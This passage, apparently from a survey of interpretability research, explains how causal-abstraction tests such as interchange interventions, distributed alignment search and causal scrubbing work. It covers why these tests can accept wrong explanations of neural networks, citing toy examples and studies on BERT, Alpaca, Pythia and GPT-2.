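h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

Suppose we hypothesize that h₁ stores x₁. We use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. After the swap, the algorithm outputs "true" because both inputs are now 1. In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94. They sum to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the hypothesis fails.

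But the network does represent its two inputs separately, along directions rotated 20 degrees from the neurons' axes. If we define y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂, then y₁ is exactly x₁ and y₂ is exactly x₂. Swapping y₁ and converting back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions automatically. The researcher picks a layer, an algorithm, and the number of directions k that a variable may occupy. A matrix R rotates the layer's activations into new coordinates, and each swap then has three steps:

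1. Compute R·h for the base and for the source.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's vector with those of the source's.
3. Rotate the result back with the inverse of R and let the network finish its computation.

An algorithm with two variables has two such blocks of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the remaining coordinates as a space for activity that has no bearing on the behaviour. The search adjusts R by gradient descent to minimise

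Σ over bases and sources of loss(network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the swap)

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, so the search can change where it looks but not what the network computes.

### Results on a small network and two language models

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. They tested three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The table gives the interchange-intervention accuracy in the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer.

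| What the algorithm stores | Learned directions | Best groups of neurons found by trying many | Groups of neurons closest to the learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The match appeared only with the learned directions, so a researcher who tried only groups of neurons would have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the natural algorithm. The learned scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples used for the search. In the third layer, the score for the first algorithm fell to 0.50, probably because the network had already combined the two comparisons into its answer.

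The same study fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm that stores whether the first word implies the second, and whether the sentences contain a negation, reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But the researchers could split the directions for the relation between the words almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity, with scores of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two words there, not the relation between them. The same check on the small network scored about 0.51, so its directions did hold the comparison. A variable can therefore be mislabeled even when the algorithm scores perfectly, so it's worth checking whether the directions hold something simpler.

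Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that they did not train further. The prompt told it to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts. Their version of the search also learns how many directions each variable needs. They compared four algorithms:

| What the algorithm stores | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
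|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | at least 0.85 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single interval | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the ordinary questions correctly, so the first two algorithms did about as well as one could expect. The two are compatible, since the first is a less detailed version of the second. The result favours checking the limits over computing a midpoint, but the midpoint algorithm's score of 0.72 is still about halfway between the random rotation's 0.60 and the model's ordinary accuracy.

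Because the search uses the algorithm's predictions as its training targets, it might also produce a match that the network never learned. Geiger and colleagues checked this by running the search on networks with random weights, which solved the matching task only at chance level. The search could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because it had so many random connections to choose from. A high score is therefore more convincing when the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size. Restricting the alignment map to rotations also matters, because the test can become uninformative if the map has no limits.

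### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a related test called *causal scrubbing*. An interchange intervention tests a prediction about how a swap will change the output. Causal scrubbing swaps only activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable, so the swaps should change nothing if the hypothesis is correct.

Suppose again that the hypothesis is that L stores a + b. This partial sum is 3 for both the base input (1, 2, 3) and the input (3, 0, 8). If the hypothesis is right, we can replace the activations at L with those from (3, 0, 8) and the output will still be 6. If L stores b + c instead, the output will be 1 + 8 = 9. The full procedure replaces activations throughout the network. The part that supposedly holds c receives activations from another input with c = 3, and parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant receive activations from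 random inputs. Researchers then measure how much of the original performance remains.

Erik Jenner and colleagues compared the methods on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, and found that each accepts some explanations that the other rejects. The clearest case is the hypothesis that every part of the digit network passes on all the information it receives. Under this hypothesis, scrubbing can swap activations only between identical inputs, so it changes nothing and the hypothesis passes. The same hypothesis fails the interchange test because it never predicts a total.

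Scrubbing as they describe it also compares average outputs, so errors can cancel. If the swaps raised the total by 2 for half of the inputs and lowered it by 2 for the rest, the average would not change. Every one of these cases would count as a failure under interchange-intervention accuracy.

Scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it treats the routes from a component to the output as separate. Suppose that a component B affects the output both directly and through a component C. An ordinary swap at B sends the same new value along both routes. Scrubbing can send B's value from one input along the direct route and its value from another input through C. This can expose mistakes that ordinary swaps miss, although the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

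Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm, so it can't establish that interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the network. This seems a good reason to prefer interchange interventions for testing claims about which algorithm a network uses. Scrubbing is useful when the hypothesis is less complete, for instance when it specifies which information affects the training loss but not how to calculate it.

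Both methods check only the final output. Suppose someone added a useless step to the digit algorithm, such as computing a × b and then discarding it, and assigned that step to neurons that the network ignores. Swapping values there would change neither the network's output nor the algorithm's, so the step would pass every test. Jenner and colleagues conclude that 100% accuracy does not by itself prove a full causal abstraction when the algorithm has several intermediate variables. One would also have to compare the intermediate values, which requires writing down or learning the translation between activations and variables.

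The number of variables each test swaps at once also matters. Suppose a network computes the same yes-or-no answer in five places and outputs the majority. An explanation that describes four of them correctly and the fifth wrongly will pass every test that swaps one place at a time, because the other four still form a majority. Swapping three places together, including the fifth, can reveal the mistake. Early interchange experiments swapped only one variable at a time, but later ones allow several.

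### How to read a partial match

Few trained networks match a simple algorithm exactly, so researchers need a way to grade the fit. In the 2025 framework, the grade depends on three choices: how to measure the difference between two results, how often to include each intervention, and how to summarise the differences. To calculate interchange-intervention accuracy, researchers score each swap as right or wrong and average the scores. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead uses the largest difference that any intervention produces.

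These choices can lead to very different grades. Geiger and colleagues compare two models that add the last digits of two numbers. One keeps only the last digit of the result and the other keeps all of it, so for 7 and 5 they give 2 and 12. With random digits, the results match in 55% of cases and differ by 10 in the rest, so the average difference is 4.5 and the largest is 10. The average may be enough for a general description of the network, but someone relying on the algorithm to rule out a dangerous output would need the largest difference.

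Researchers also have to compare a score with the score an irrelevant location would get. Swapping activations that don't affect the network's answer counts as correct whenever the algorithm's answer should also stay the same. If 40% of the swaps should change a yes-or-no answer, an irrelevant location scores 60%. Wu and colleagues give a similar reason for the higher random baseline of two of their algorithms.

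Even well above that baseline, a score below 100% has several possible explanations. The network may use the algorithm but make mistakes, as Alpaca did on 15% of ordinary questions. Or it may use the algorithm for only some inputs. On a yes-or-no task, a score of 90% could mean that the swaps work perfectly for 80% of cases and no better than chance for the rest. The 2021 study by Geiger and colleagues checked for this by searching for the largest set of examples on which the match was exact.

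The algorithm may also be wrong but often predict correctly, like the midpoint algorithm for Alpaca. Or it may be right, but the researchers chose the wrong layer, allowed too few directions, or stopped at a poor rotation. Some swaps may fail because they combine activations that never occur together in normal use. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against an algorithm than a high score is for it, unless the researchers have searched the places where the variables could plausibly be.

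## Does a successful match single out one mechanism?

Even when swaps inside a network have the effects that an algorithm predicts, the network may not use that algorithm. A different algorithm might predict the same effects, or the same algorithm might match equally well in another part of the network. The mechanism is identifiable only if the test, together with its assumptions, rules out all the alternatives. In a very small network, researchers can try every alternative and count how many the test does not rule out.

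### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks that compute simple logic functions. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two intermediate layers with three neurons each.

They first searched for circuits by testing every subset of the network's neurons and connections, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

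So many readings are possible because the type of gate depends on where one draws the line between "true" and "false". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if "true" means any activation above 0.5, and an AND gate if "true" means any activation above 1.5.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and trying to assign the intermediate steps of each to every possible group of neurons. They found 159 assignments with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, including several for each algorithm. They therefore could not tell from this test which algorithm the network used or where it carried out the steps.

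Larger networks had far more explanations. As the intermediate layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect assignment. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four functions did not reduce it further.

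These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations. The choice between two algorithms matters more, because each describes different intermediate steps.

An exhaustive search is impossible in a large network, but searching part of the network can be enough to show that the problem persists. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a similar test on pretrained language models, which covered every subset of a chosen group of neurons. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

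### Any algorithm can match any network

The XOR search assigned each step of an algorithm to whole neurons. Distributed alignment search also allows rotated directions, and some researchers want to go further, because a network might store a variable in a curved or tangled form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets five conditions:

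- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. This is true of all texts and of all digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with some room left over in each layer.
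- The network solves the task.

The network that adds three digits shows why this is enough. Suppose that it adds a and b first, but that one layer still has different activations for each of the 1,000 possible inputs. A researcher wants to show that this layer stores b + c instead, and can build a suitable map as follows:

1. Give every input its own code number. Choose the map so that an ordinary run puts the code in two of the new coordinates. One of them represents b + c, which anyone can work out from the code. The other is spare.
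2. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 1) as the source, and swap the coordinate for b + c. The two coordinates now contain different codes, which never happens in an ordinary run.
3. Work out what the algorithm would output after this swap, which is 1 + 6 = 7. Since no ordinary run uses this pair of codes, the map is free to turn it back into any unused activations. Choose activations for which the network outputs 7.

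Repeating the last two steps for every pair of different inputs gives a perfect score. The map can't run out of activations to use, because the ordinary runs can be listed, while the activations that produce any given output are too numerous to list. The same recipe would also appear to show that the layer stores a + b. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof applies the recipe to one layer at a time and uses the spare coordinates to carry information forward.

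In this construction, the map itself carries out the algorithm. The network only has to retain information about the input and be able to produce each output. A match found with an unrestricted map is therefore hardly better evidence of mechanism than a successful probe.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training could find such maps. They used rotations and non-linear maps made of reversible neural networks. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations again matched much better in the first layer than in the third. With a non-linear map the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the type of map. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an accuracy of over 80%.

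They also studied indirect object identification, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The one intermediate variable in their algorithm recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times or were reversed the second time. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy at every size when the models still had random weights.

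The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. They can still pass, perhaps because the recipe does not change ordinary runs and only determines what happens after a swap between two different inputs. A network could answer every ordinary question wrong and still pass nearly all such swaps.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the map from a limited number of examples. One of the algorithms for comparing pairs, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm. When they fitted a map for the indirect-object task on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low because the map had captured something about particular names rather than a general way to read the order of names from the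 model.

### A correlation inside a causal test

Even a very simple map can be wrong if the inputs vary too little. Consider a program with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. It copies X₁ to X₃ and then X₃ to the output. It also copies X₂ to X₄, but does nothing with X₄. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are equal in all the available data, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A proposed explanation has three variables in a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃. Someone matches Y₁ to X₂, Y₂ to X₃, and Y₃ to the output. This explanation names the wrong input as the cause, but it passes:

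| Input (X₁, X₂) | Intervention | Program's output | Explanation's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | set X₃ and Y₂ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | set X₃ and Y₂ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows the mistake, but that input never occurs in the data. The interventions do not reveal it either, because they overwrite X₃, which cuts it off from both inputs. They establish that X₃ affects the output, but the only evidence that X₂ affects X₃ is that the two are always equal in the data. This correlation is spurious, like the one between water backgrounds and waterbirds, and the test does not detect the problem because it never changes one input without the other.

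An explanation can reasonably be limited to certain inputs, because networks often learn mechanisms that work for typical inputs and fail on unusual ones. Limiting this explanation to inputs where X₁ = X₂ makes its predictions correct, but its claim that X₂ produces the output is still false. Even for the input (1, 1), the program reads the 1 from X₁.

For any limited set of test inputs, one can write a second program that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on another. No method could rule out all such programs without assumptions about untested inputs. This is a sound defence against the complaint that the explanation fails to generalise, but it does not address the puzzle's problem, which is that the test failed to detect that X₂ does nothing, even though this is clear from the program's code.

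### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem about unrestricted maps but deny that it is a disaster. They say a network implements an algorithm if we can obtain the algorithm in two steps. We first describe the network's state in new variables, using a reversible function, and then group those variables and ignore any left over.

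Under this definition, nearly every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, unless we restrict the reversible function. Geiger and colleagues point out that such a match still meets an interventionist's requirements for a cause. For every change to a variable in the algorithm, some change to the network has the corresponding effect, and changing one variable leaves the others unchanged.

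They show how little this requires with a circuit for comparing pairs. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Their circuit also checks whether the first pair matches, but it never uses the result and instead calculates the answer in one step from all four objects.

We can still find the natural algorithm in this circuit. The second pair matches exactly when the unused result and the final answer are equal, so we can define the missing variable from those two. But intervening on the new variables takes more than overwriting a value. To set "the first pair matches" to true, we must fix the unused result at true and also rewrite the final step so that it depends only on the second pair, which adds structure that the circuit lacked.

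Geiger and colleagues say that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but the algorithm may not be a good explanation of the circuit's behaviour. A good explanation should help to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child does this by judging each pair separately, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows too, once they can tell up from down. A complicated map fitted to the shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this.

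This standard explains what was wrong with the map that failed on unfamiliar names. It also fits the X₁ and X₂ puzzle, but the new inputs must separate the rival explanations, which more cases of (0, 0) and (1, 1) would not do.

An even less demanding response is to require only prediction and control, and to accept that several explanations may provide them. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state what the explanation is for. It works when the surviving explanations agree on everything the user cares about. Here they disagree about how changing X₂ affects the program's output, so it would not work for an engineer who wanted to control the output that way.

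### Linear maps and simple maps

Researchers most often respond by allowing only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation is too rigid to contain the table of codes and outputs that the theorem needs. Geiger and colleagues also argue that if a linear function can extract information from the activations, later layers can probably extract it easily too, since they begin by taking weighted sums. A variable that a linear map finds is therefore more likely to be one the network can use.

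The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model support this. The most complex non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The linear map's accuracy rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern suggestive but could not formally justify the restriction to linear maps. They also noticed that the linear map's accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task.

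The restriction is a problem if networks store some variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues accept that small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, can do this, but they knew of no example in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues believe that such examples exist, and mention the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The disagreement is partly about what counts as linear. Geiger and colleagues count such features as linear with more than one dimension, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle, even though it cannot reduce the circle to a single direction.

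A linear map can also produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything.

To see how a rotation can make this neuron look like a cause, let the added neuron be −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Let the model's own direction for number be −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural, with "are" as the output whenever it is positive. A researcher rotates the two by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate that mixes them equally:

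| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | +1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | +0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ only in gender, but the swap moves the state along both axes and pushes it past zero in the number direction. The result appears to confirm an absurd algorithm in which women take plural verbs. The model's ordinary outputs would reveal the mistake here, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman", but a researcher who looked only at swaps between a man and a woman could miss it.

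Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It needs one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that controls the output, even if the model never connects them. Trained models contain many directions of both types. They found parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Restricting the map keeps it from matching everything, but a high score with a linear map can still reflect a false match.

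If two explanations pass, one could choose between them by simplicity, preferring the smaller circuit or the simpler map. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their small networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account. For maps, nobody has a principled rule for how much more accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Researchers debated the same question about probes and never settled it.

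The argument for simplicity is stronger when it rests on how networks learn. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that trained networks tend to favour solutions with short descriptions, and that generalisation often appears together with algorithm-like structure in the activations. The Pythia results fit this, because simpler maps became sufficient as training went on.

### When different explanations count as the same

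Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motion using different quantities, but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that different explanations of a network may sometimes be equivalent in the same way. Researchers could then report the whole class of equivalent explanations instead of choosing one.

The evidence on whether circuits form such classes is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying the inputs while keeping the task the same. It found circuits that had different structures but were functionally interchangeable. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found under different defensible analysis choices were not interchangeable.

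A third result suggests that some tasks involve more than one mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Both circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variant in only 43 pairs. Treating all the circuits for a task as equivalent would hide such differences, so researchers need to test separately whether the circuits are interchangeable.

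In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to compare mechanisms without describing them. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they make a variant of each by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. They then check whether each model's activations are closer to its own variant's or to the other model's. Two sets of activations are close if linear functions can convert each into the other with little error.

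If both models use the same mechanism, their own variants should be closer only about half of the time. Each round makes two such comparisons, one per model. With s as the number of times in n rounds that a model's own variant was closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

After 100 rounds, the score is 1 if a model's own variant was closer in 100 of the 200 comparisons, and 0 if it was closer in all 200.

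Sun and Toneva checked the method on networks whose mechanisms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and turned each into 100 networks with different weights and structures. Scores were high for networks that shared a program. They averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflected how different the programs were.

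They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If this result holds up, a researcher could study the mechanism in Pythia-160M and apply the findings to a model with 2.8 billion parameters. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

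They also prove limits on what similar activations can show. In simplified form, the upper bound is

distance between interpretations ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + distance between activations + error terms

κ measures how much the networks that implement one interpretation can differ from each other. An interpretation as vague as "it gives the right answer" fits very different networks, so its κ is large. When κ is large, similar activations are only weak evidence about whether two interpretations are equivalent.

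The method seems most useful for extending a well-tested explanation from one model to another. It can't show which explanation of the first model is right. For the language models, it also relied on circuits from earlier work to identify which components were safe to change. If those circuits were incomplete, some of the variants may not have had the same mechanism.

### Testing the tests

Nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network, so it is hard to tell whether a test has accepted a wrong one. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by simulating ten systems that scientists already understand, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and the MOS 6502 computer chip. For each system, they wrote a correct high-level explanation and a map from the system to that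 explanation, then made broken versions. They compared more than thirty measures of how well an explanation fits.

Measures based on matching outputs, similar representations or shared information did not reliably separate good explanations from broken ones. Measures based on causal abstraction did best, but their performance varied. Interchange-intervention accuracy, which ignores the intermediate values, detected the mistake in only two of six small experiments, each designed to expose a particular mistake.

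Méloux and colleagues' own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six. For each intervention, it compares the values that the explanation predicts with the values that the system produces, after the map has translated them:

error = average over interventions of D(explanation's values, translated system's values)

D measures the difference between the two, and it can cover intermediate variables as well as the output. Some interventions also change parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If these parts are irrelevant, changing them should not affect the translated values. Without this check, D missed two of the six mistakes.

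The same check would solve the X₁ and X₂ puzzle. The wrong explanation leaves out X₁, so the test would change X₁ alone, in effect creating the input (1, 0) that the data lacked. The output would then change, though under the wrong explanation it should stay the same.

The number of interventions needed to detect a mistake in an explanation depends mainly on how rarely the mistake affects the result. The researchers tested this on transformers they compiled from a program for ranking numbers. Their broken explanation was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens once in ℓ lists of length ℓ. Detecting the mistake with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ interventions, or 25 for a list of ten numbers. The size of the transformer made little difference.

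A low error does not show that the map is sensible. The researchers wrote all the maps in the benchmark by hand, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. It is harder for such a map to pass when each variable must have its own separate parts of the system, and when several variables are changed at once. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each variable is represented.

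## Does an intervention show what the network does when left alone?

The swaps and searches described so far all measure a network's output in a state the researcher created. That output is evidence about ordinary runs only if the state resembles those that real inputs produce. Otherwise, the network may produce the expected answer through a pathway it never uses in ordinary runs.

### How a swap leaves the natural range

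An activation is *natural* if some real input produces it. Copying part of one natural activation into another can produce a mixture that is not natural. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r centred at (0, 0). The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge of the disc. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces (r, r), whose distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% more than the radius.

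If the activations fill the disc evenly and we pick the two inputs at random, about one patch in ten produces an activation outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that always contains the patched activations is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods move activations in language models: alignment search, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations of two conditions. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this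 does not invalidate the methods, because some departures from natural activations don't matter.

### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum h₁ + h₂. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ may produce an activation that no input produces, but the sum stays the same. In general, a change v is harmless to a later computation ψ if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural activation x. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since this change would matter to someone studying what h₁ contributes separately.

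A departure is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units that add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
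- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Each class has two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B activations to turn them into A activations.

| Activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
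| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Its success therefore shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

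A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of this network, the first patched activation still produces the answer A when a separate context value is below 0.75, but produces a third class, C, when that value is above 0.75. On natural inputs, no context value below 1 could produce C. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would consider the patch safe.

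### The dispute over subspace patching

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had shown that patching a single direction can create a causal pathway instead of finding one. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because the output does not depend on it. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, because it never varies.

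With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, we patch the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally. The base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5). The patch adds half the difference in h₁ + h₂, which is 2, to each of these two units. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for x = 5, although h₃ is still 1. The difference in the disconnected unit, h₁, has activated the dormant unit, h₂. The parasite features in the last section arise in the same way.

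Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. They used alignment search to look for the direction that encodes whether the right name comes first or second in the indirect-object task. One search covered a feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each word position separately. It lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and the original circuit study found that it contributed little. The other search covered the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

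The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which is the intended effect.

| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
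| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The block has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its internal dimensions have no effect on its output. Removing this disconnected part from the learned direction eliminated most of the effect of patching it. Patching the whole block slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that doesn't affect the three name movers. There, the effect was large whether the patch used the learned direction, that direction without its disconnected part, or the whole stream.

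Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most feed-forward blocks that lie between two communicating components, because the activations there will usually vary with the feature and some direction can usually affect the output, whatever the block normally does. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

They found the same pattern when they patched a direction to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why, in earlier work on model editing, changing a layer's weights could overwrite a fact even when the layer did not seem to store it. The edit can create a new pathway, so its success isn't evidence of where the fact was stored.

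Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. They apply the test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the copying network. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the proper effect, so the test would wrongly reject h₃.

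The 20% depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Patching along a direction uses a vector of length 1, and when the shortened vector is rescaled to that length, the output is 5, with no loss. But the suspect mixture of h₁ and h₂ then passes the test too, because removing its disconnected part leaves the same direction. This network is therefore too small for the test to separate the good direction from the bad one. This result supports Wu and colleagues' warning about the test, but not their figure.

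Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer as intended in only 4.2% of cases, although the model did the task correctly 91.6% of the time. They would count 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with such an effect could together change the answer.

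For the factual task, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction only has to make the model repeat the source's answer, and probably would not work for other facts.

The two papers also disagree about whether a block with no overall effect can contain two active signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but think it unlikely for every block between two communicating components. That seems right, especially since the directions also appear in blocks with random weights. Still, a careful user of alignment search would have discarded a direction that scored 4.2%. Neither paper established how often a high-scoring direction works through a dormant pathway, because nobody knew the true mechanism in the models they studied.

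### Planting hidden pathways

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

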